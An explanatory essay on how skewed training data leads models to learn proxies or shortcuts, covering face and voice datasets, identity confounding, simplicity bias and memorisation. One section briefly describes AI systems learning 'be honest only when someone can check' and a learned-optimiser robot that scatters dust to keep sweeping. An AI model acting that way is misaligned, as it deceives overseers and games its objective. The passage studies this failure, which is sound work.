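# How skewed training data makes a model learn the wrong concept, and how to detect it

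## How a dataset can teach the wrong concept

Developers train a machine learning model on examples labeled with the right answers, adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. Usually several rules fit the same examples. The rule the developers want the model to learn, such as "this voice shows signs of depression", is the intended concept. A proxy is a different rule that gives mostly the same answers on the training data, such as "this voice belongs to one of the depressed people in the dataset". Papers also call a proxy a shortcut or a spurious feature. Proxies arise easily when a dataset is skewed, meaning that its make-up differs from that of the cases the model will have to handle.

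Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs released in 2007, is a well-documented case of a lopsided dataset. Its makers built it to help researchers develop programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the report by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues that introduced the collection, counts 13,233 images of 5,749 people, an average of 2.3 each. Only 1,680 of them have more than one image. According to *lfw readme*, the instructions that come with the images, George W. Bush, then president of the United States, has 530. That is 4% of the collection.

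A second paper under the same title, by Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008), gives the full distribution, which condenses to this:

| Images per person | People | Share of people | Images | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,069 | 70.8% | 4,069 | 30.7% |
| 2–10 | 1,537 | 26.7% | 4,990 | 37.7% |
| 11–80 | 138 | 2.4% | 3,034 | 22.9% |
| 81 or more | 5 | 0.09% | 1,140 | 8.6% |

This pattern comes from news coverage, since press photographers follow a president almost daily, while most other people make the news once. The photographs come from an earlier project, *Names and Faces in the News*, for which Berg, Berg and colleagues collected about half a million captioned pictures from Yahoo News over roughly two years. They found hundreds or even thousands of pictures of a few individuals, but only one or a few of a great many others. They did not regard this as a defect, because word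 frequencies have the same long tail and they expected real applications to have it too, such as an airport camera that films the same guards and airline staff every day and most passengers hardly ever.

Huang's team then ran a face-detection program over the pictures, removed duplicates, and dropped every face they could not name from the caption or general knowledge. The detector skewed the collection towards people facing the camera, and the naming step probably skewed it a little further towards famous people. The *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page now warns that the collection has very few children, no babies, hardly anyone over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities barely appear or are missing.

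Huang and colleagues designed their tests to account for this unevenness. Bush's 530 photographs can form 140,185 different matching pairs, while a person with two photographs yields only one. So to assemble matching pairs, they first drew a person, giving everyone with at least two images the same chance, and then drew two of that person's images. They also kept anyone who appeared in the training pairs out of the test pairs. None of these sources describes a program that learned Bush's face instead of learning to match faces in general, so the collection only illustrates how uneven a dataset can be. But if a developer reuses the images for another purpose, such as training a model to judge age, and splits them at random, the data will still be uneven and these safeguards will no longer apply.

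### Training, testing and rules that agree

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it on labelled examples, a program feeds it an example, such as a voice recording, and compares its output with the label someone gave that example, such as "depressed". A formula called the loss expresses the mismatch as a number. The program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with more examples, going through the dataset many times. The designers influence the result through the examples and labels, and through technical choices such as the model's structure, but they don't separately define the concept they have in mind anywhere in the procedure.

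Low loss on the training examples proves little, because a large model can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and score the trained model on those, which is called a held-out test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers usually choose these examples at random, so that they come from the same distribution as the training examples. A model that has only memorised individual examples fails such a test, but one that has learned a proxy can pass it, because whatever made the proxy work in training is also present in the test examples.

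The same paper demonstrates this with a toy dataset. Each image contained a star or a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network learned to sort them and did very well on new images made the same way. On images with the shapes in other positions, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned where stars and moons appear.

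At least three rules fit that training set: classifying by the object's shape, by its location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would pick shape without thinking about it. Geirhos and colleagues stress that no network could infer this preference from the images, which support all three rules equally. They add that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used location this way. Something other than the data therefore determines which rule a network learns.

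Psychologists know the problem from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen examined the horse's abilities and found no trick. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. The horse answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

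### Concentration and association

Skew takes two main forms, concentration and association. Concentration means that a few people, authors or places supply most of the examples. Labeled Faces in the Wild shows this to a modest degree, because its five most photographed people supply a disproportionate share of the images. Association means that an irrelevant feature appears with the label more often in the training data than in use. The standard example, which Geirhos and colleagues also use, is a cow on grass. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand in a meadow, a model can label them correctly by detecting grass, and it then fails on a cow on a beach.

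Let *a* be a feature that should not matter, such as the speaker's identity or the background, and let *y* be the label. Concentration means that *P*(*a*), the frequency of each value of *a*, differs between training and use, with a few values making up most of the training data. Association means that *P*(*y* | *a*), the probability of the label given the feature, differs between training and use. A dataset can have either without the other. For example, a thousand photographs from a thousand farms, all showing cows on grass, have no concentration of sources but a very strong association between cows and grass.

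*Change is Hard* (2023), a study of what happens when subgroups change in frequency between training and use, makes nearly the same distinction. Its "attribute imbalance" is close to concentration, and its "spurious correlation" is close to association. It also has a category called "attribute generalization" for attributes that appear only at test time. Using a medical model on a new patient falls into this category, because the patient's identity is a value of *a* that was not in the training data.

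Labeled Faces in the Wild also contains cues of the association kind. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey of research on the collection, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right 99.2% of the time with whole images, and 94.27% of the time when the face was cut out, leaving only parts of the hair, the body and the background. Guessing gives 50%. The 94.27% figure needs some care, because hair is a fair clue to who somebody is and the viewers already knew many of the celebrities. Even so, a program could score well on this task with very little information about faces.

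Concentration produces a proxy only when a person's identity helps predict the label. Suppose one man supplies half the recordings in a depression dataset, and he was depressed in half of them and well in the other half. Recognising his voice does not help a model predict the label. But when researchers recruit a group of patients and a group of healthy volunteers, each person normally has a fixed label. Identity then predicts the label perfectly for everyone in the dataset, and concentration reduces the number of voices a model has to learn to reduce its training error.

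### Twenty people and a thousand recordings

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A research team has 1,000 voice recordings from 20 people, ten ill and ten healthy. Four people, two ill and two healthy, supplied 800 of the recordings. The other sixteen supplied the remaining 200, about a dozen each. The team randomly sets aside 200 of the 1,000 recordings for testing and trains a model on the rest.

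Now imagine a model that has learned to recognise the four frequent speakers, remembers which of them are ill, and guesses whenever it hears anyone else. About 160 of the 200 test recordings come from the four, and the model gets all of those right. It gets about half of the other 40 right by luck. The total is 180 out of 200, or 90%. In general, if the speakers whom the model recognises account for a share *c* of the recordings, its expected score is

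*c* + (1 − *c*)/2 = (1 + *c*)/2,

which gives 90% for *c* = 0.8. On recordings of people outside the dataset, *c* is zero and the score is 50%. This model knows nothing about the illness.

A second model that has learned real signs of illness in the voice scores 80% on both the held-out test and new patients. A team that picks the model with the best test score will instead pick the one that recognises four people.

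Collecting a larger test set in the same way does not help. With 200 test recordings, measured accuracy varies by about two percentage points around 90%. With 20,000 recordings from the same speakers in the same proportions, it would be almost exactly 90%. Both tests correctly measure accuracy on recordings like those in the dataset, but the team wanted to know the accuracy on other people. A test set with the same skew as the training data cannot show whether the model learned the proxy or the intended concept, because the proxy also gives accurate predictions on such data.

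Scoring by person gives a partial warning. The model is right every time for four speakers and half the time for sixteen, so its accuracy averaged over people is (4 × 100% + 16 × 50%)/20, or 60%. Huang and colleagues ask anyone who uses their face collection to test programs that name the person in a picture to report this kind of average alongside the ordinary one. The warning disappears once the model has learned all twenty voices, because both averages then reach 100% while accuracy on new people stays at 50%. Splitting the data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets, removes the advantage the model gets from knowing the test speakers' voices. The medical studies that compare the two ways of splitting show how large this kind of advantage is.

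Putting different people in the training and test sets does not stop a model from learning a proxy that is associated with the label. If the team recorded all the ill people in a clinic and all the healthy ones at home, a model could tell the groups apart by the echo of the room. It would also succeed with new speakers, as long as the ill ones were again recorded in that clinic and the healthy ones at home. A test exposes a proxy only if it breaks the link between the proxy and the label, so somebody has to suspect that link first. More training data does not remove the problem either, since Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large and varied datasets contain many opportunities for a model to learn proxies.

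### The examples as a specification

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, define AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. They point out that most current methods approach this through the training data. Developers fine-tune a language model on chosen examples of good behaviour, or train it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers specify the behaviour they want only through these examples, so if two rules fit every example, the data doesn't show which rule they meant.

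If the examples of honest answers all come from conversations in which a person could check the facts, they fit both "be honest" and "be honest when someone can check". A model that learned either rule would get a perfect score on a held-out test from the same conversations. The voice model's problem is easier to fix, because the team can recruit new speakers. It is much harder to assemble test cases in which nobody can check the answer and yet the tester knows whether it was honest.

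Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that alignment requires a mathematical theory of how patterns in data shape the inner workings of a model. This is open to dispute because, as they acknowledge, machine learning has reached its present abilities with almost no such theory, and trial and error may continue to be enough. They reply that engineers improved the steam engine by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary, but this comparison is suggestive at best. The stars and moons example is enough by itself to establish their more modest claim, that two models can perform equally well in training and behave differently afterwards.

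Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had described the same gap under the name unidentifiability. A dataset often contains too little information to pin down one concept, so many rules besides the one the programmers intended do well in training. The paper mainly concerns models that are themselves optimisers, which search through possible actions or plans for those that score highest on an internal objective. It uses the term proxy alignment for cases where such a model pursues a stand-in for the objective that its training rewarded. One example is a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. This keeps the floor clean in training, but given the chance later, the robot scatters the dust again so that it can keep sweeping. In another example, an agent that learned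 to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may later head for red objects that are not doors. Researchers have since produced this kind of failure in trained agents.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the 2019 paper was speculative, and its term is narrower than the everyday sense of "proxy". They note that ordinary image classifiers do not, in general, perform any optimisation of their own. The same is true of the voice model that recognises four speakers. It relies on a proxy in the everyday sense, but it has no internal objective that could be misaligned.

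## Why training settles on the proxy

When several rules fit the same examples, training tends to favour the simpler ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. It usually helps, because simple rules often carry over to new cases. But a proxy is often simpler than the intended concept. For example, a patch of green is simpler than the shape of a cow. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out how much data a learner should need before it switches from a simple rule to a better one.

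### The cost of a rule in bits

They start from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a form of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset when that person already has the recordings or images. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. An elaborate rule takes more bits to send but leaves less to correct. The best rule for the dataset is the one with the smallest total,

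total bits = *L* + *N* × *h*,

where *L* is the length of the rule, *N* is the number of examples and *h* is the average number of correction bits per example.

The value of *h* depends on how accurate the rule is. In an efficient code, a label to which the rule gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. A rule that is right 95% of the time, and has that much confidence in its answers, costs 0.074 bits when it is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, or 0.286 bits on average. With two possible labels, a rule that is right with probability *q* costs

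*h* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

The proxy has the smaller total as long as the dataset is small, because it has the shorter description. Setting the two totals equal gives the crossover point:

*N*\* = (*L*<sub>intended</sub> − *L*<sub>proxy</sub>) / (*h*<sub>proxy</sub> − *h*<sub>intended</sub>).

This is the number of extra bits it takes to describe the intended rule, divided by the number of bits that rule saves per example. Suppose that the intended rule is right 99% of the time and takes 2,000 bits more to describe than the proxy. The crossover then depends on how good the proxy is:

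| Accuracy of the proxy | Correction bits per example | Bits the intended rule saves per example | Examples before the proxy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.730 | about 2,700 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.388 | about 5,200 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.206 | about 9,700 |
| 98% | 0.141 | 0.061 | about 33,000 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0 | never |

Raising the proxy's accuracy from 95% to 98% more than triples the data needed to displace it. If the proxy is as accurate as the intended rule on the training distribution, no amount of data from that distribution will displace it. Identity is often such a proxy in medical datasets.

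### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in an image was below 5. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label 75% of the time, while the digit always determined the label. If the compression account is right, a network trained on few examples should use colour, and one trained on many should use the digit.

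The researchers trained networks from scratch on datasets of many sizes. To find out which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The networks switched from colour to digit at about the dataset size the theory predicted, but gradually rather than in the jump it predicted. The switch came at a smaller dataset size when the researchers made colour less reliable.

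A second version of the experiment shows that more data can also do harm. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit rule to 85% accuracy. Half the images came from an environment in which red meant one label, and half from an environment in which it meant the other, so colour alone did not predict the label. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image contained a watermark, one of 50 patterns specific to the image's environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour.

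Memorising the watermark patterns takes many bits, but a digit rule that is right 85% of the time leaves 0.61 bits per example to correct, so with enough examples memorising saves more bits than it uses. Networks trained on intermediate amounts of data relied on the digit, while those trained on more data relied on the watermarks, which would be no help in an environment with unfamiliar patterns. The amount of data that favours the intended rule thus has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and Marty and colleagues point out that restricting the data can then protect that rule. The upper limit exists only when some environment-specific cue predicts the training labels better than the intended concept does, but noisy labels make that quite likely.

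Across all the versions they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule, so the researchers estimated it by training a network on one feature alone, with more and more data, and adding up the excess loss before it had mastered the feature. By this measure, a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows only that how quickly a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will use when both are present. It used one small network with two hidden layers, because the estimates require so much retraining. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the intended rule, since a pretrained model already contains part of it, but they did not test this.

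### When it pays to remember a person

The same reasoning applies to concentration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that storing one person's vocal signature and label takes 50 bits and saves 0.5 bits on each of that person's records. Storing it saves bits overall once the person has more than 100 records. A model saves half a bit per record if it is otherwise right 89% of the time and becomes certain when it recognises the speaker.

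In the earlier example of twenty speakers, the four frequent ones each had about 160 recordings in the training set, and the other sixteen had about ten each. Memorising a speaker would take 50 bits. It would save 80 bits for each frequent speaker but only 5 for each of the others. On these numbers, memorising only the four frequent speakers uses the fewest bits, and the model in that example did the same.

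The number of people also matters. Suppose the intended rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time, so it needs about 2,080 bits in total for 1,000 recordings. Memorising everybody takes 1,000 bits if the recordings come from 20 people and 10,000 bits if they come from 200. The two totals are equal at about 42 people. A team could therefore make the intended rule need fewer bits than the proxy by spreading the same number of recordings across more people.

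The closest measured analogue is in language models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The models memorised almost nothing until the biographies reached a certain share of the data, and then memorised them rapidly. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mixture with 320,000 biographies, scored near zero as their share rose from 10% to 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a share of 20%, it still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

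Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity where it reduces the loss most. Until biographies reach a threshold share of the training data, learning more about web text reduces the loss more than learning the biographies. In the invented example, the threshold is a number of records instead, because the simple formula puts no limit on the size of the model. The figure of 100 records should therefore not be applied to real systems. The experiment does support the general point about concentration. When the researchers kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the models memorised significantly more.

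### Easy features come first

The compression account compares finished rules. But a model reaches its rule gradually through gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the loss, and the order in which the model learns features affects which rule it ends up with.

*Position* (2026), an essay that argues for studying how models change during training, collects evidence about this order. Networks first learn how the average input differs between classes, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models first learn how common each word is and which word tends to follow which. The essay also questions whether this is a bias of networks, since simple patterns may just occur more often in the data people collect. In that case, networks would be learning frequent patterns first.

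The best-known extreme case is a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. As *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. The 0 always came with the car and the 1 with the truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not change this. The 2026 work reports, however, that networks do use the photograph when one selects their highest-ranked internal components, which it treats as the most important features.

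The training algorithm also affects whether a model learns the proxy. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model using a small random batch of examples at a time, with Muon, a newer method that learns features at more even rates. The researchers added a misleading pixel to images of digits. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the dominant feature, the digit. When the pixel was brighter, SGD concentrated on it instead, and Muon did better. Simplicity bias therefore helps when the intended concept is the easiest feature to learn, and changing the algorithm does not always prevent a model from learning a proxy.

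### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input, which depends on things like its size in an image. They generated data with two features and varied both properties independently. Networks often relied on the more available feature even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this effect.

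They also prove that a simplified network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 whenever *a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂. Here *a* is how much a feature is amplified in the input, and *μ* is how far the two classes lie from the midpoint between them, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has *μ* = 1.28 and one that is right 85% of the time has *μ* = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature if that feature is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other. Amplification has no such effect in a linear network. The proof treats the network as very wide and relies on mathematical approximations. It gives only the direction of the bias, so the size has to be measured in experiments.

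Hermann and colleagues ran several experiments on ResNet-18, an image network. In one, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, and the network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if that colour was the less reliable of the two. Another used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell steeply, much more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

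Marty and colleagues' practical measure may explain this better than counting bits in the abstract. A network probably needs fewer examples to learn a feature that fills most of the image, but a large background does not obviously take fewer bits to describe than a small one.

### How a learned proxy slows down the intended rule

A proxy that a network learns first can also hinder what it learns later, because gradient descent makes large adjustments only for examples that the network still gets wrong or is unsure about. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates the size of this effect.

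Suppose that a proxy gives the right label for a share *q* of the training examples. With the usual loss function, the adjustment for an example is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. An untrained network assigns 1/2 everywhere. Once part of the network has learned the proxy and has the appropriate confidence in it, it assigns 1 − *q* to the wrong label on ordinary examples and *q* on the exceptions. The average is

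*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Dividing by the original 1/2 gives 4*q*(1 − *q*), the factor by which the proxy shrinks the push towards the intended rule. The push falls to 36% of what it would have been if *q* is 90%, and to about 4% if *q* is 99%.

The network still makes progress on the intended rule, but more slowly. In experiments with an endless supply of new examples, it eventually learned the intended rule perfectly even when the proxy was right 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay worsened final performance. The network also kept the proxy after learning the intended rule, with different groups of neurons computing each. Qiu and colleagues observed this separation but did not prove that it must happen, and their derivation of the factor assumes it. They also found tasks in which a network learned both features at the same time, so networks do not always learn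 the proxy first.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removed that assumption for one simple task. An input is a string of *d* numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third number equals the label except in a small share of cases, and a network can read it directly. The remaining numbers are noise.

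The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained by SGD on new examples at every step. In a very short first phase, the weights that connect each neuron to the proxy line up with that neuron's output weight. These proxy weights then grow exponentially and soon determine nearly all the predictions. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate but start much smaller. The last phase takes up most of training. By then the network classifies ordinary examples confidently, so they barely change the weights, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. As *d* increases, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn XOR without the proxy.

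The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the strings get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with strings of length 100 and a fixed share of exceptions. When that share was large enough, the proxy's weights grew and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the proxy. This is consistent with the crossover formula, in which the intended rule saves fewer bits per example when exceptions are rarer, so the proxy should last longer.

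### Memorised exceptions

The network in the XOR theorem never trains on the same example twice, so it cannot memorise examples. Most real training goes through a fixed dataset many times, which lets a large network learn a proxy and memorise the exceptions to it.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), using Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, which in these pictures correlates with being a woman. They measured error in the group where the model did worst, which for large models was blond men. They gave small groups extra weight in training, because without it even small models did badly on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images. As they widened the network, average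 error fell but worst-group error rose above 60%, even though the largest networks made no errors on the training images. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best large model 42.4%.

Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In their simulation of 3,000 examples, the proxy matched the label 90% of the time, so a model that used it had to memorise about 300 exceptions. They made the intended features noisy enough that the best possible rule based on them is right about 84% of the time, which leaves about 480 examples to memorise. Large models used the proxy, which needed less memorisation. When ordinary examples and exceptions were equal in number, the proxy would have left 1,500 to memorise, and larger models did better on the worst group.

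Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many additional noise inputs, which it can use to memorise individual examples because the noise differs from one example to the next. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, and the noise meets certain conditions, this model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Without the noise inputs, error on that group can stay below a quarter.

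Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that a proxy may do no lasting damage if the model cannot memorise examples. They also studied a linear model that learned the proxy faster than the intended feature. When the examples had no random details of their own, the model learned the proxy first, but the exceptions kept the loss above zero until the model moved to the intended feature. When each example had its own random details, the model used them to memorise the exceptions. The loss then reached zero, and nothing pushed the model to learn the intended feature. They proved both outcomes in the limit of very many examples.

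The evidence for larger networks is experimental. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised exceptions to a small group of neurons, which strongly affect accuracy on the exceptions in the training data but hardly affect accuracy on ordinary examples. What these neurons store does not carry over to new exceptions. In Bayat and colleagues' tests on CelebA, a model trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 95.6%, but only 47.2% on the worst group. Perfect accuracy on rare training examples is therefore no evidence that a model has learned to handle new ones.

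### Geometric and statistical skew

Sagawa's simulation gives the proxy an advantage by making the intended features noisy. But networks also use backgrounds even when the object's shape determines the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for reasons this happens in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They studied linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks and found two mechanisms, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew. Both result from an association between an irrelevant feature and the label.

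Geometric skew concerns how large a classifier's weights have to be. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent run for long enough approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that get every training example right by a fixed margin. Larger datasets generally need larger weights, probably because they contain more unusual examples. Classifying every cow and camel by shape therefore takes larger weights than using the background for most pictures and shape only for the few exceptions. This resembles the compression argument, with the size of the weights in place of bits.

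Their theorem gives a lower bound on the weight the classifier puts on the proxy. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify everything by shape. If the proxy takes the values +1 and −1 and the margin is 1, the weight on the proxy is at least 1 − 2√*r*. For *r* = 0.04, that is 0.6. Reversing the proxy in a test image shifts the classifier's output by twice the weight, so by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any image that was classified correctly by a margin of 1 or less.

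Statistical skew arises because real training stops after a finite time. At the first step, every example has about the same loss, so the classifier moves towards any feature that agrees with most labels. The push towards a proxy that is right in a fraction *q* of cases is proportional to 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 for a proxy that is right 90% of the time. Further training can undo this if geometric skew is absent, but the adjustments get smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the proxy's relative influence shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. Halving the influence that remains after 1,000 units of time would require training for about 1,000,000 units in total.

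They then tested statistical skew by itself in real networks. They first built a dataset with two copies of every image, one with a proxy that agreed with the label and one with a proxy that disagreed. For a second dataset, they duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. The duplicates added no new images, so the geometry was unchanged. A fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on small photographs both relied more on the proxy when trained on the second dataset.

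This is also relevant to concentration, although the experiment did not include data from individual people. Many nearly identical recordings of one person are much like duplicates. They add little variety, but each one pushes the model towards that person's characteristics early in training.

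## Models that recognise the person instead of the condition

The imaginary voice model that memorised four speakers is a case of identity confounding, in which a model predicts the label by recognising whose record it is processing. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single measurement can be enough to identify the person. In its example, two healthy people always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of the disease, but a model trained on some of each person's recordings can classify the rest perfectly, even though it is right only about half the time on new people.

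The two scores come from two ways of dividing the data. A record-wise split assigns records to the training and test sets at random, so the same person can appear in both. A subject-wise split prevents this by putting all of a person's records in one set. Saeb and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the intended use. A model that will diagnose new patients needs a subject-wise test. An app that follows one patient over time may be trained on that patient's earlier records, provided the test records come from a later date. A random record-wise split doesn't match either use.

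They also simulated the problem. Each measurement *y* was the sum of a disease effect, a fixed peculiarity of the person and variation between records, plus a little extra noise:

*y* = *aβ* + *bu* + *cv* + noise,

where *β* is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, *u* stays the same for all of one person's records, and *v* changes with every record. A larger *b* means that people differ more for reasons unrelated to the disease. This makes a new person harder to diagnose and a familiar one easier to recognise. With only a few people in the data, raising *b* greatly increased the error in subject-wise tests but left the record-wise error unchanged. When the researchers applied the trained models to ten additional simulated people, the errors were close to the subject-wise estimates. The difference between the two splits narrowed as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, but it did not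 disappear. In their review of studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, almost half had used record-wise splits.

### A split in which only the overlap varies

The gap between a record-wise and a subject-wise score can have other causes, because the two splits usually have different test records and sometimes different amounts of training data. In April 2026, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, removed both differences with a size-matched split. They used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom scored above the cut-off for depression on a questionnaire. They took out the interviewer and the silences and cut the rest into 6,545 segments of five utterances each. The procedure was as follows:

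1. Divide the people at random into two groups. One had 151 people and 5,117 segments, and the other had 38 people and 1,428 segments.
2. Halve each of the 38 people's segments. One set of halves, 714 segments in all, is the test set. Keep the other 714 in reserve.
3. Train one model on the 5,117 segments from the 151 people, so that it never encounters the test speakers.
4. Train a second model on the same number of segments, after replacing 714 randomly chosen ones with the reserve.
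5. Score both models on the same 714 test segments.

The models built on wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, two networks pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. These are four of the results:

| Model | Accuracy on new speakers | Accuracy on speakers also in training | Speaker identification with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
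| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned, combining all layers | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R with hand-designed features, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

Random guessing among 38 speakers would be right 2.63% of the time. The XLS-R model could hardly tell the speakers apart, and it gained only eight points from the overlap. But speaker identification alone doesn't show how much a model relies on identity. The frozen network's features identified speakers better than the fine-tuned network's did, yet the fine-tuned network gained almost twice as much from the overlap. The 39-point difference between the fine-tuned network's two scores is better evidence that it relied on particular speakers or their recordings, because the test set and the amount of training data were the same for both.

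Yeh and colleagues do not report how many test segments came from depressed people, but one can infer the class shares from another of their results. One XLS-R variant had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 score of 0.7077 with both training sets. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.) A model that always gives the same answer would get exactly these two scores if that answer were right for 391 of the 714 segments. Always giving the more common answer is therefore very probably 54.76% accurate, and the fine-tuned model beats that by only four points on new speakers.

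Even those four points may be due to chance. If a model tends to give the same answer for all of one person's segments, the test has only about 38 independent cases, and accuracy has a standard error of about eight points. The 70.31% in the table is nearly two standard errors above the baseline, but it is also the best result from twelve configurations. These results are compatible with either a weak signal of depression in the voice or none. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 39-point gap. The procedure left only the proportion of depressed speech in the two training sets unmatched, and that is not a plausible explanation either, because the sets had 4,403 segments in common.

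### One interview per person

Each participant in DAIC-WOZ gave a single interview, so the reserve segments share a voice, a room, a microphone and a day with the test segments. The size-matched split measures the combined benefit of having all four in training, and no analysis of this dataset can fully separate the effect of the voice from that of the recording session.

In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, October 2026), some of the same researchers averaged four properties of each participant's speech: pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration. Averages from two halves of the same interview had correlations of 0.84 to 0.996 with each other, but the averages' correlations with the depression score were at most 0.044 in either direction. These four features distinguish speakers but hardly track depression,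 though a large network can use many others. The researchers also analysed 13,600 daily video diaries by 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. When they compared each person's diaries from different days, changes in the voice were almost unrelated to that day's symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

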